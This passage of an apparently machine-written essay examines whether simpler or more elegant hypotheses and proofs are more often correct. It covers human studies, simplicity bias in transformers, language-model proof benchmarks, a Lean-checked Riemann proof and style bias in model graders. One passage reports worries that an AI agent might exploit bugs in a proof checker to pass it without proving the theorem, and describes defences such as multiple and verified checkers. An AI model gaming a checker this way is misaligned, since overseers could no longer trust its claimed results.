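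A better defence is that the tests didn't measure what Rota had in mind. The students had only just met the idea of an uncountable set, so few could have seen how the theorem fits into the rest of mathematics. Kinnear and Inglis looked separately at six questions about applying the proof's ideas elsewhere, which are closer to Rota's meaning. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.13 with aesthetic ratings, still too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. Rota was also writing about mathematicians, whereas this study used one proof and students at one university.

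The result is therefore a stronger objection to trusting novices' sense of beauty than to Rota's account of experts. It still undermines the idea that anyone who finds a proof beautiful must have understood it. The students' ratings of precision were more informative, since those who did better on the tests tended to rate the proof as more precise. Someone's judgment that a proof is careful may therefore be better evidence than their judgment that it is profound.

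### One cause or two

People's preference for simple explanations is easier to compare with a correct answer, because an experimenter can set the probabilities. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments in which the simpler explanation was the one with fewer causes. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. Participants also received information about how common the diseases were.

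People in Lombrozo's experiments tended to choose the simpler of two explanations unless the odds favoured the complex one by a factor of about four. Suppose an alien has two symptoms. Disease A causes both and affects 2% of aliens. Diseases B and C cause one symptom each, and 20% of aliens have each of them, independently. Then 4% of aliens have both B and C, so the two-disease explanation is about twice as likely as A alone, but people would still tend to choose A. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also later overestimated how common its disease was.

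The preference for explaining symptoms with one disease rather than two is often sensible. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) explain that people may assume diseases are rare, in which case having one is generally more likely than having two. If each disease independently affects 1% of aliens, a particular disease is 100 times as common as a particular pair. But someone who already knows how common the diseases are doesn't need to rely on this preference.

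People also don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults who each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in the alien example. It was modest when either one cause or two causes acting together could explain a single effect. Under another causal structure, people preferred the complex explanation.

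In Lombrozo's last experiment, people gave up the simpler explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured the complex one. This suggests that people rely on simplicity most when they lack clear information about what is likely. A rater who compares two AI-written arguments and can't check either will often lack that information.

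## Do language models prefer simpler hypotheses, and are they right to?

A language model can show a preference for simplicity in its predictions, by following a simple rule when a complex one fits the data equally well, or in its statements, by calling one hypothesis simpler or better than another. The two may not agree, because training corrects the model's predictions against what actually came next, while its statement that a theory is simple may only copy how people use the word. Researchers have learned a good deal about the predictions but very little about the statements.

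### Following the simpler rule

For *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on random sequences of symbols. The chance of each symbol depended on only the previous symbol in half of the sequences, and on the previous three in the other half. Any one-symbol rule can be written as a three-symbol rule in which the other two symbols have no effect, so a network could have used three-symbol rules for every sequence.

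The trained networks didn't do this. When a new sequence came from a one-symbol rule, a network predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol had followed the latest one earlier in the sequence. When the sequence came from a three-symbol rule, it used the latest three. Its weights were fixed by then, so it had to identify the right kind of rule from the sequence itself.

Deora and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian penalty for flexibility. For a long sequence of T symbols and a kind of rule with k adjustable probabilities,

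log(probability of the sequence) ≈ log(probability under the best-fitting rule) − (k/2) log T

With an alphabet of three symbols, a one-symbol rule has 6 adjustable probabilities and a three-symbol rule has 54. In a sequence of 300 symbols, each adjustable probability lowers a rule's score by about 2.9 units of log-probability, so the three-symbol rule has to fit better by about 137 units, or 0.46 per symbol, to score higher than the one-symbol rule. In a sequence of 3,000 symbols, it has to fit better by only 0.06 per symbol. If the three-symbol rule is the true one, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to the length of the sequence while the penalty grows much more slowly, so with enough data it scores higher.

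A second experiment shows more clearly why this preference is sensible. The networks had to predict a weighted sum of 20 inputs, and in the simple version the last ten weights were all zero. Fifteen examples are too few to determine 20 weights, so many different settings fit them perfectly, but they are more than enough to determine ten. If the true rule used all 20 inputs, a rule using only the first ten would almost never fit all fifteen examples exactly. When such a rule did fit, the network's predictions followed it.

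The preference also depended on what the networks had seen in training. Networks trained only on three-symbol rules kept using three-symbol statistics when a one-symbol rule had produced the sequence. As the share of one-symbol sequences in the training data grew, networks had more trouble learning the three-symbol rules and tended to treat every sequence as simple. In the main experiment, half of the training sequences and half of the possible test cases came from simple rules, so the design guaranteed that the networks' implicit prior was correct. Kelly's objection to the Bayesian argument was that nobody has a good reason to give the simple theory half of the initial probability. The experiment's design provided such a reason, but there may be none for theories about nature.

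Deora and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They gave it labeled strings of five to seven binary digits. A simple rule set the label to the first digit, and a complex rule set it to the most common value among three chosen digits. When both rules fitted all the examples, GPT-4 labeled a new string by the simple rule. When the labels came from the complex rule and contradicted the simple one, its answers agreed more with the complex rule.

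The second result is limited evidence because GPT-4 may never have found the complex rule. If every label differs from the first digit, then "the opposite of the first digit" also fits every example and gives the same answer as the complex rule on the test string. The experiment used 50 prompts and one pair of rules, so it is an early check on an old model. It also didn't test which rule GPT-4 would judge to be simpler.

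### A bias that comes before the data

A network's preference for simplicity doesn't come entirely from its training examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven binary digits and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, each giving an answer for every input. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 answers.

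Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halved the probability of a particular function but doubled the number of functions at that level, so the networks produced functions of every complexity about equally often. This resembles Solomonoff's prior over programs, except that this prior came from the structure of the network and not from anyone's choice.

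To test whether this bias explains why networks predict well, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test half. When the true function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

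This helps explain the success of the very flexible models that pose a problem for classical learning theory, such as the polynomial of degree 1,000. Networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity also did worse on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. Real images have a lot of regular structure, so simple functions tend to suit them.

The same bias helps little when the true function is complex. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex functions, and on the handwritten digits the advantage of the stronger bias shrank as the researchers replaced more of the labels with wrong ones. The strongly biased network also usually learned a function simpler than the true one. Mingard and colleagues warn that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find. A preference for simplicity can also make a network more likely to learn a wrong rule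 that fits the training data. If nearly all the photographs of cows in a training set show grass, and "green background" is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, a network could score well in training by detecting grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

These experiments used small networks, not language models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from other biases that arise during training.

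### Explaining observations with fewer assumptions

Predicting the next symbol doesn't require a model to write down a hypothesis. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to do that. Their program builds each puzzle in four steps:

1. It creates a family tree of invented categories, with facts such as "each gergit is a dalpist", "Amy is a gergit" and "dalpists are rainy".
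2. It hides some of these facts, which become the answer.
3. For each hidden fact, it produces about three observations that the fact would explain.
4. It turns everything left into English.

In an easy puzzle, Amy, Pamela and Jerry belong to different kinds of dalpist, and all three are rainy. The intended answer is that dalpists are rainy. Because the categories are invented, a model can't rely on facts about real animals.

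Sun and Saparov score each answer in three ways. It is weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. The third score measures parsimony:

quality = (average number of times the answer's hypotheses are used) ÷ (average number of times the hidden facts are used)

Each average is the mean number of times a hypothesis appears in the proofs of the observations, and an answer that doesn't explain every observation scores zero. In the paper's example, the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each of these three times, for an average of 3. A model might instead give five hypotheses, keeping the first two, replacing the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adding "all cats are hairy". The proofs use these 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for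 an average of 2, so the answer's quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

With one hidden fact and the shallowest tree, every model scored above 80% on both measures of correctness. Scores fell as the trees got deeper. At four levels, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained the observations in nearly half of the puzzles about which category an individual belonged to, but in only around 10% of those about which category contained another.

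Puzzles with several hidden facts were harder. When the trees grew from one level to two, accuracy dropped from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, though stated facts rose from 9 to 14. At four levels, with about 47 stated facts, every model still explained the observations at least 20% of the time, but the models rarely found the simplest explanation.

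The newer reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, consistently outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B. On shallow trees, they often came close to explaining the observations every time. Their answers matched the hidden facts notably less often, and that gap widened as the trees grew. The most common error at every size was an unnecessary hypothesis. For example, one model answered that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy, but the second claim follows from the first because the puzzle stated that dropants are gompers.

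So these models often fail to find the simplest explanation, but that doesn't mean their explanations are less likely to be true. If every gomper is rainy and dropants are gompers, then every dropant must be rainy, so adding that claim doesn't make the explanation less probable. In the five-hypothesis answer, the separate claims about rats and squirrels follow from "all rodents are mammals", which also covers mice. Everything else in that answer also follows from the three hidden facts and the rest of the family tree. Since adding a claim never makes a hypothesis more probable, the answer that scored 0.67 can't be less probable than the one that scored 1.

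Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that theories with fewer basic assumptions are more probable, which is the claim in dispute. Their score makes more sense as a measure of how much each hypothesis explains. Three people compared candidate answers to 100 puzzles, with instructions to choose the one that best and most concisely explained the observations. The score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, while a rule based only on length matched it 51% of the time. A general hypothesis is also more useful than a list of narrow ones because it makes predictions about new cases. In these puzzles the general hypothesis is also true, but only because the program that generated them hid a general fact.

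### Simple or probable?

Lombrozo's experiments on people set simplicity against probability by telling participants how common each alien disease was. No 2026 study of language models does exactly this, though several come close.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and models a machine and four objects, two of which could switch it on. Either object was enough under one rule, while the other rule required both. Participants chose which combinations to test, then named the objects and the rule. The table shows how often they got everything right.

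| | Either object is enough | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) calls a similar earlier finding a bias that models share with human adults. But a preference for simple causes is only part of the explanation, because a rule that requires two objects also takes more tests to identify. If one object switches the machine on, a single test shows that it works alone. If a pair switches it on, either object might have done it, or both might be necessary. GPT-5 ran enough good tests to score almost perfectly on both the one-object and two-object rules.

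Medical diagnosis is closer to Lombrozo's question, since one disease or several may explain a patient's symptoms. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated patients who had between one and four conditions. No model identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. On one of the two collections of cases, GPT-5.6 identified the exact set for 27% of patients with one condition, 6% of those with two, and none of those with three or four. The full records contained enough information to identify most sets, since a simple statistical method could recover between 79% and 99% of them.

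GPT-5.6's failure to find both conditions in some patients seems to come more from poor use of evidence than from a preference for simplicity. The model tended to pursue whichever condition the patient's first complaints suggested, and when two conditions were equally severe, it found that one about twice as often as the other. This pattern could suggest a preference for a single explanation, especially since it persisted when the models were instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. But the models also added wrong diagnoses, even for patients with only one condition, and when the researchers made GPT-5.6 ask more questions, it mostly added more wrong diagnoses. A model that strongly preferred few causes would have given shorter lists.

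Models can also err in favour of the more complicated claim. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a well-known psychology puzzle, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the original puzzle, but all 500 times on an edited version it judged the more detailed claim more probable, as people often do. It may have learned the answer to the famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it.

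The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are elegant, unifying and simple, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that training on what people find compelling pushes language models towards lovely explanations. In experiments on tuning software, models often chose actions that worked but gave the wrong reasons for them, and their explanations were equally coherent whether the reasons were right or wrong. That is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it is coherent. But the experiments didn't measure simplicity, so they can't show whether simpler explanations were right more or less often.

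None of these studies tests whether the hypothesis a model judges simpler is more likely to be true, and no other published study seems to either. Researchers could test this by collecting pairs of rival hypotheses that scientists had proposed before the deciding experiment, asking a model which hypothesis in each pair is simpler, and counting how often its choice turned out to be correct. The experiments would have to be more recent than the model's training data. Otherwise the model might call a theory simple because it was trained on textbooks that praised the theory after it succeeded.

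## Are elegant machine-written proofs more often correct?

Proofs are a good way to test whether a model's elegant work is more often correct than its laborious work. A careful reader or a computer can check a proof right away, whereas scientists can wait decades to learn which of two hypotheses is true. Language models also write many wrong proofs, which supply the incorrect examples that the studies of mathematicians' taste lacked.

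### The case for short proofs

A model can make a mistake at any step of a proof. Suppose it gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A proof with n steps has no mistakes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.55 for 60. If half of the proofs in a pool have 20 steps and half have 60, a correct proof is about 2.1 times as likely as an incorrect one to be short, so shortness is evidence of correctness.

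This assumes that a step in a short proof is no more likely to be wrong than a step in a long one. If the 20-step proof reaches the same result by taking bigger steps, each with three times the risk of error, its probability of being correct is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, and the advantage disappears.

A proof can also be short because it leaves out the hard step. "The remaining cases are similar" takes one line, but proving those cases might take three pages, and one of them might fail. A proof with such a gap is incomplete even if its other steps are sound. If 40% of the 20-step proofs omit something essential and none of the 60-step proofs do, only 49% of the short proofs are correct, compared with 55% of the long ones. The short proofs are more likely to be correct only if fewer than a third of them have gaps.

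A clear strategy may protect a proof against errors better than brevity does. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, point out that one misplaced sign can invalidate a long argument. But if the author has isolated the main difficulties and dealt with each in turn, a reader can probably repair a local error without abandoning the plan. If readers could repair half of the mistakes in a 60-step proof, its chance of surviving would rise from 55% to 74%. Strictly speaking, a proof that needs repair isn't correct, but its central idea may still establish the theorem. This is a reason to trust clear organisation, which many people count as part of elegance, but not a reason to prefer fewer steps.

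### Shorter reasoning and right answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2025 several research groups compared the length of this reasoning with the correctness of the answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that longer responses were more often wrong across six sets of mathematics problems. This was true even of complete responses well under the maximum length, so running out of space doesn't explain it. On science questions, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1.

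Question difficulty alone could produce this pattern. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found longer reasoning on questions that models got wrong, and suggests that those questions were harder and needed more steps. Suppose a model writes about 2,000 words on each easy question and gets 90% of them right, and writes about 10,000 words on each hard question and gets 30% right. Its long answers will be wrong far more often than its short ones, even if length has no effect on accuracy for any single question.

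Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the answer with the shortest reasoning was right more often than a randomly chosen one for almost all the models, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks. It was right up to 34.5 points more often than the answer with the longest reasoning.

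So shorter reasoning seems to be evidence of a correct answer, at least for the models of early 2025. This is probably because long reasoning includes false starts, which a finished proof can leave out. These studies also scored final answers, so a short chain of reasoning that skipped its justification still counted as correct if the answer was correct. There is no such general pattern for finished proofs. As noted earlier, wrong proofs are shorter than correct ones for some models and longer for others.

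### Comparing correct proofs

The most detailed evidence on finished proofs comes from ProofRank, Petrov and colleagues' benchmark of 382 competition problems. A solution counted as correct only if it reached the right answer and justified its steps.

Petrov and colleagues compared 13 leading models on conciseness, computational ease (avoiding heavy calculation) and cognitive simplicity (being easy to follow). To score conciseness, they had a second model shorten each proof without changing its argument. A proof that can be cut from 900 words to 300 scores 3, and lower scores are better. Two proofs tie if their scores differ by 10% or less. Cognitive simplicity depends on the techniques a proof uses and on how many non-obvious connections a reader has to make.

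When the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, chose between two proofs of the same problem, it agreed with human judges 82% of the time on computational ease and 85% of the time on cognitive simplicity. Petrov and colleagues considered measuring conciseness by word count, but a proof may be long because the problem is hard. Word count matched people's judgments of conciseness only 42% of the time. The researchers' own measure matched those judgments 60% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

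The human judges also compared some proofs directly for elegance, which the instructions described as a simple, creative or unexpectedly efficient argument. Their judgments of elegance had a correlation of 0.51 with computational ease and almost none with conciseness. Of the three qualities measured, avoiding calculation comes closest to what these judges meant by "elegant". Three of the four judges were authors of the study, and they agreed with each other on elegance more often (89%) than with the fourth (73%).

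The main comparison covered only pairs of correct proofs, because a proof could otherwise have won by leaving out the difficult part and its calculation. Petrov and colleagues turned the results into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model with a 400-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
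|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1345 | 1151 | 1145 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 |

The three most accurate models also wrote the proofs with the least calculation, so a model can be both elegant and reliable. But across all 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and each of these qualities was only 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With so few models, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance.

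The positive link between accuracy and computational ease comes entirely from the top three models. Among the other ten, the rank correlation in the published ratings is about −0.6, so the more accurate models tended to write proofs with more calculation. Ten models are too few to establish a rule, but these results don't support the idea that models whose proofs use less calculation are generally more accurate.

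Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 models and the fourth-highest rating for computational ease. Petrov and colleagues read its proofs and found that it tended to try more elegant approaches, for example in geometry, where the other models commonly used brute-force calculation. GLM-5 solved far more problems than Qwen and had the lowest rating for computational ease. Elegant approaches may even be riskier. Petrov and colleagues note that heavy calculation is typically more rigorous and less likely to omit small but important steps.

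### Adding the wrong proofs

A reader who can't check a proof doesn't know whether it belongs in a comparison of correct ones. Petrov and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with every solution included, right or wrong. If wrong proofs looked as laborious as correct ones, the ratings should have stayed roughly the same. These are the changes in computational ease for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct proofs only | All proofs |
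|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1609 | 1233 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1566 | 1311 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1636 | 1335 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 829 | 980 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1151 | 1477 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1414 | 1473 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's expected share of wins against a model rated 1200 falls from 74% to 52%. Only about 7% of its solutions were wrong, so most of the added comparisons paired one of its correct proofs with another model's failed proof, which often looked easier. Step-3.5-Flash rose because its wrong solutions were often very high-level arguments that avoided the details.

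Petrov and colleagues ran this test on four qualities: the three above and how much a model's approaches vary over repeated attempts. The five most accurate models lost rating in 18 of 20 cases, and the other eight gained in 26 of 32. The pattern was clearest for computational ease and cognitive simplicity, where the top five lost every time and the others gained in 14 of 16 cases. It was weaker for conciseness, where only three of the top five lost. Wrong proofs seem to need less computation and be easier to follow than correct ones, but they are not reliably more concise.

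Adding noisier comparisons could also have pulled all the ratings towards the middle. That may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's fall, but it can't explain why Qwen3.5-397B's already high rating for computational ease rose further, or why Gemini 3.7 Flash's already low rating fell.

Checking the final answer doesn't remove the problem. In another version of the test, Petrov and colleagues counted every proof that reached the right answer, even if its justification was incomplete. Fifty of the 52 changes went in the same direction as before, and 39 were smaller. Gemini 3 Flash gained more than when all its proofs counted, so the proofs that helped it most seem to have been those that reached the right answer without fully justifying it.

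This suggests that, of two unchecked proofs of a competition problem, the one with less calculation could well be less likely to be correct. But the ratings describe models, so they can't be used to work out how often a single elegant proof is correct. To calculate a likelihood ratio, researchers could compare correct and incorrect attempts by the same model at the same problem, which would prevent differences between models from distorting the result. Petrov and colleagues already had four attempts per problem from each model to measure variety, so much of the data exists.

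The problems are also easier to grade than research mathematics, and the models that judged simplicity and correctness make mistakes. In a sample of 200 solutions, the correctness check wrongly passed ten that omitted an important step. Counting incomplete proofs as correct probably makes the difference between correct and incorrect proofs look smaller than it is.

### Asking a model to be brief

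Petrov and colleagues also instructed 11 of the models to write in particular styles. This is closer to an experiment because each model solved the same problems with and without the instruction. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Instruction | Median change | Worst change for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise (mild) | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Be concise (strong) | −10.9 | −31.7 |
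| Use less calculation | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Use more calculation | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Make the proof easier to follow | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Make the proof harder to follow | −1.1 | −11.8 |

Strong pressure to be concise reduced accuracy the most, because the models skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof. The step-count argument is flawed because the instruction didn't reduce the mathematics needed, so the models shortened the proofs partly by leaving some of it out. Accuracy fell by 31.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, but rose by 5 for Gemini 3 Flash. The mild instruction produced more than half of the strong instruction's gain in conciseness with half the loss in accuracy.

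Some of the lost accuracy may matter little to a reader who only wants the answer, because a proof that reaches the right answer but omits a necessary step counts as incorrect here. A reader who wants to check the argument or build on it needs the missing step.

The instruction to use less calculation raised the models' ratings for computational ease by a median of 250 points, while accuracy fell slightly. A model can therefore make its proofs look considerably less reliant on calculation when asked, without solving more problems. A reader would need to know what the user asked for before treating a proof's limited use of calculation as evidence of correctness.

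### When a computer has checked the proof

In research mathematics, a growing number of machine-written proofs come with a check that ignores style. The most extreme case is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude in the language Lean. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. If one claimed proof in 1,000 were right, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for elegance would raise the chance only from 0.10% to 0.15%. Readers also had almost nothing to find elegant, because Alpöge released the code and a four-page note but no paper.

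The step-count argument fails for this proof because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the author can find the error and try again. A long proof that passes the checker is therefore no less likely to be correct than a short one. Without a checker, if each of this proof's 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the probability that all of them were right would be about 1 in 24 million.

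The checker must itself be reliable. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. One safeguard is to run the same proof through many separately written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to verify the checker. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof. They also ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

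Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a model takes "natural numbers" to include zero, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution, and the model can produce a formally valid proof that the theorem is false. A real mismatch appears in one of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is only one of the paper's corollaries, according to the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user.

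A short, familiar theorem statement is easier to check for mistakes, though its shortness doesn't make the theorem more likely to be true. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in its own file, using only definitions from Mathlib, a public library that experts had already vetted. A person could then inspect the statement without reading the 17 million lines of proof.

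Mathematicians have said much more about whether they can understand these proofs than about whether they find them elegant. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version of his proof ran to over 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this figure was a joke. The proof is correct, but it is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

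*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) mentions Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced on the same day. According to Vakil, Masullo wrote it without AI, but readers who examined it with AI tools have since pointed out possible flaws. Landymore, who seems to mean the same paper, says it is under 1,000 pages long, so the certified proof is at least 60 times as long as the one in doubt. A single pair can't show how often long proofs are correct, but it shows how badly length can mislead when only one of the proofs has been through a checker.

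Researchers can't estimate the likelihood ratio from the released research proofs either, because companies rarely publish proofs that failed their checks. A survey of the elegance of OpenAI's papers would therefore have the same defect as the surveys of published human proofs. Researchers would also need the failed drafts, and mathematicians would have to judge the elegance of all the proofs before learning which ones Lean had rejected.

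### What else mathematicians want from a proof

Experienced mathematicians have long judged proofs partly by what Klowden and Tao call smell, an impression of whether an argument is convincing, formed before anyone has checked the steps. A proof smells good partly when it seems to explain why the theorem holds and which parts of the argument resolve the main difficulties. Smell has been a reasonably good guide to human proofs because the intuition that helps authors write convincing proofs also helps them get the mathematics right, and authors who lack it tend to leave visible signs of trouble.

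A language model's proof can make a good impression whether or not the mathematics is correct, because training teaches the model to write text that resembles correct human proofs. A machine-written proof can also be correct but inelegant. Klowden and Tao cite the solutions that Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof produced for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which passed a formal check but contained redundant and inexplicable steps. They expect beauty and elegance to become even more detached from formal correctness. They also warn that an AI trained only to pass such checks could write "odorless" proofs, which establish the theorem but teach the reader surprisingly little.

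Hadari and Koberda make a similar distinction about the Riemann proof. Once the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it, mathematicians could say publicly why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why the argument works, which of its ideas matter, or where else those ideas might lead.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that the AI's work isn't a proof, because a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight to people. On this definition, a proof must have some of the qualities that people call elegant. But the definition changes only what people call the code, and anyone who accepts the formal check still has the same reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis.

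Whether the code is enough depends on what someone wants from mathematics. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a checked proof provides these even if nobody can read it. López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, stresses that beauty and economy guide mathematicians' choice of problems, definitions and explanations, and are not just decoration added to a correct proof. Taste can guide these choices even if elegant proofs are no more likely than others to be right, as long as something else catches the errors.

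## How far does presentation sway model graders?

Most work goes to a model grader and never to a proof checker, so it matters how far polish alone can raise a grader's scores.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed machine-written answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The result is worrying, but it doesn't measure style bias, because the answers differed in content as well as style.

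### Holding the content fixed

To isolate style bias, researchers take one piece of work, change only its presentation, and have the same grader score both versions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, set this out formally for research ideas. In simplified notation, let S be an idea's substance, T and T′ two ways of presenting it, and J the grader's score:

style shift = J(S, T′) − J(S, T)

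If the grader responds only to substance, the shift should be close to zero.

Model graders sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by also sending each original prompt twice. If rewriting the prompt changes 20 verdicts in 100 and repeating it changes 4, for example, they count only the extra 16.

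The rewrite may also change more than the style. Language models usually write these versions, and a model told to make an explanation sound angry may also make a step less clear. Ji and colleagues had two people compare 320 rewritten ideas with their sources. The two judged the scientific substance to be the same in 93% of pairs and the quality to be the same in 91%. In the remaining pairs, a fair grader might well have changed its score.

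The result also depends on which answer the researchers rewrite. If a grader is biased against padding and the researchers pad only the worse of two answers, the grader will choose the better answer more often, and its bias will look like accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they padded the better answer.

Nearly all such studies vary wording, formatting or length, and none varies the elegance of the idea. For example, one can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, or pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each total 101, or 5,050. Pairing is the more elegant method even when the write-up is clumsy. A study of style bias would take one of these solutions and add headings, slang or padding. A study of elegance would need both methods, each written well and badly, to test whether the grader's verdict depended on the method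 or the write-up.

A grader has only the write-up to judge an idea by, so if headings raise its scores, they may well affect its judgments of elegance too. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it. If headings don't affect its scores, we can infer less about its judgments of elegance, because the grader may still be unable to recognise an elegant idea.

### Grading university proofs

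*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of model graders with experts on university proofs. Five models attempted 272 late undergraduate or early graduate problems in ten subjects. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

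The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the graders. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming the experts' verdicts are correct.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Unsound proofs passed | Sound proofs passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 98% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 88% | 2.2 |
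| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 91% | 2.4 |

A passing grade from Llama 4 Maverick raises the chance that a proof is sound from 68% to only 73%. A passing grade from GPT-5.2 Pro raises it to 83%, which is useful but falls well short of verifying the proof.

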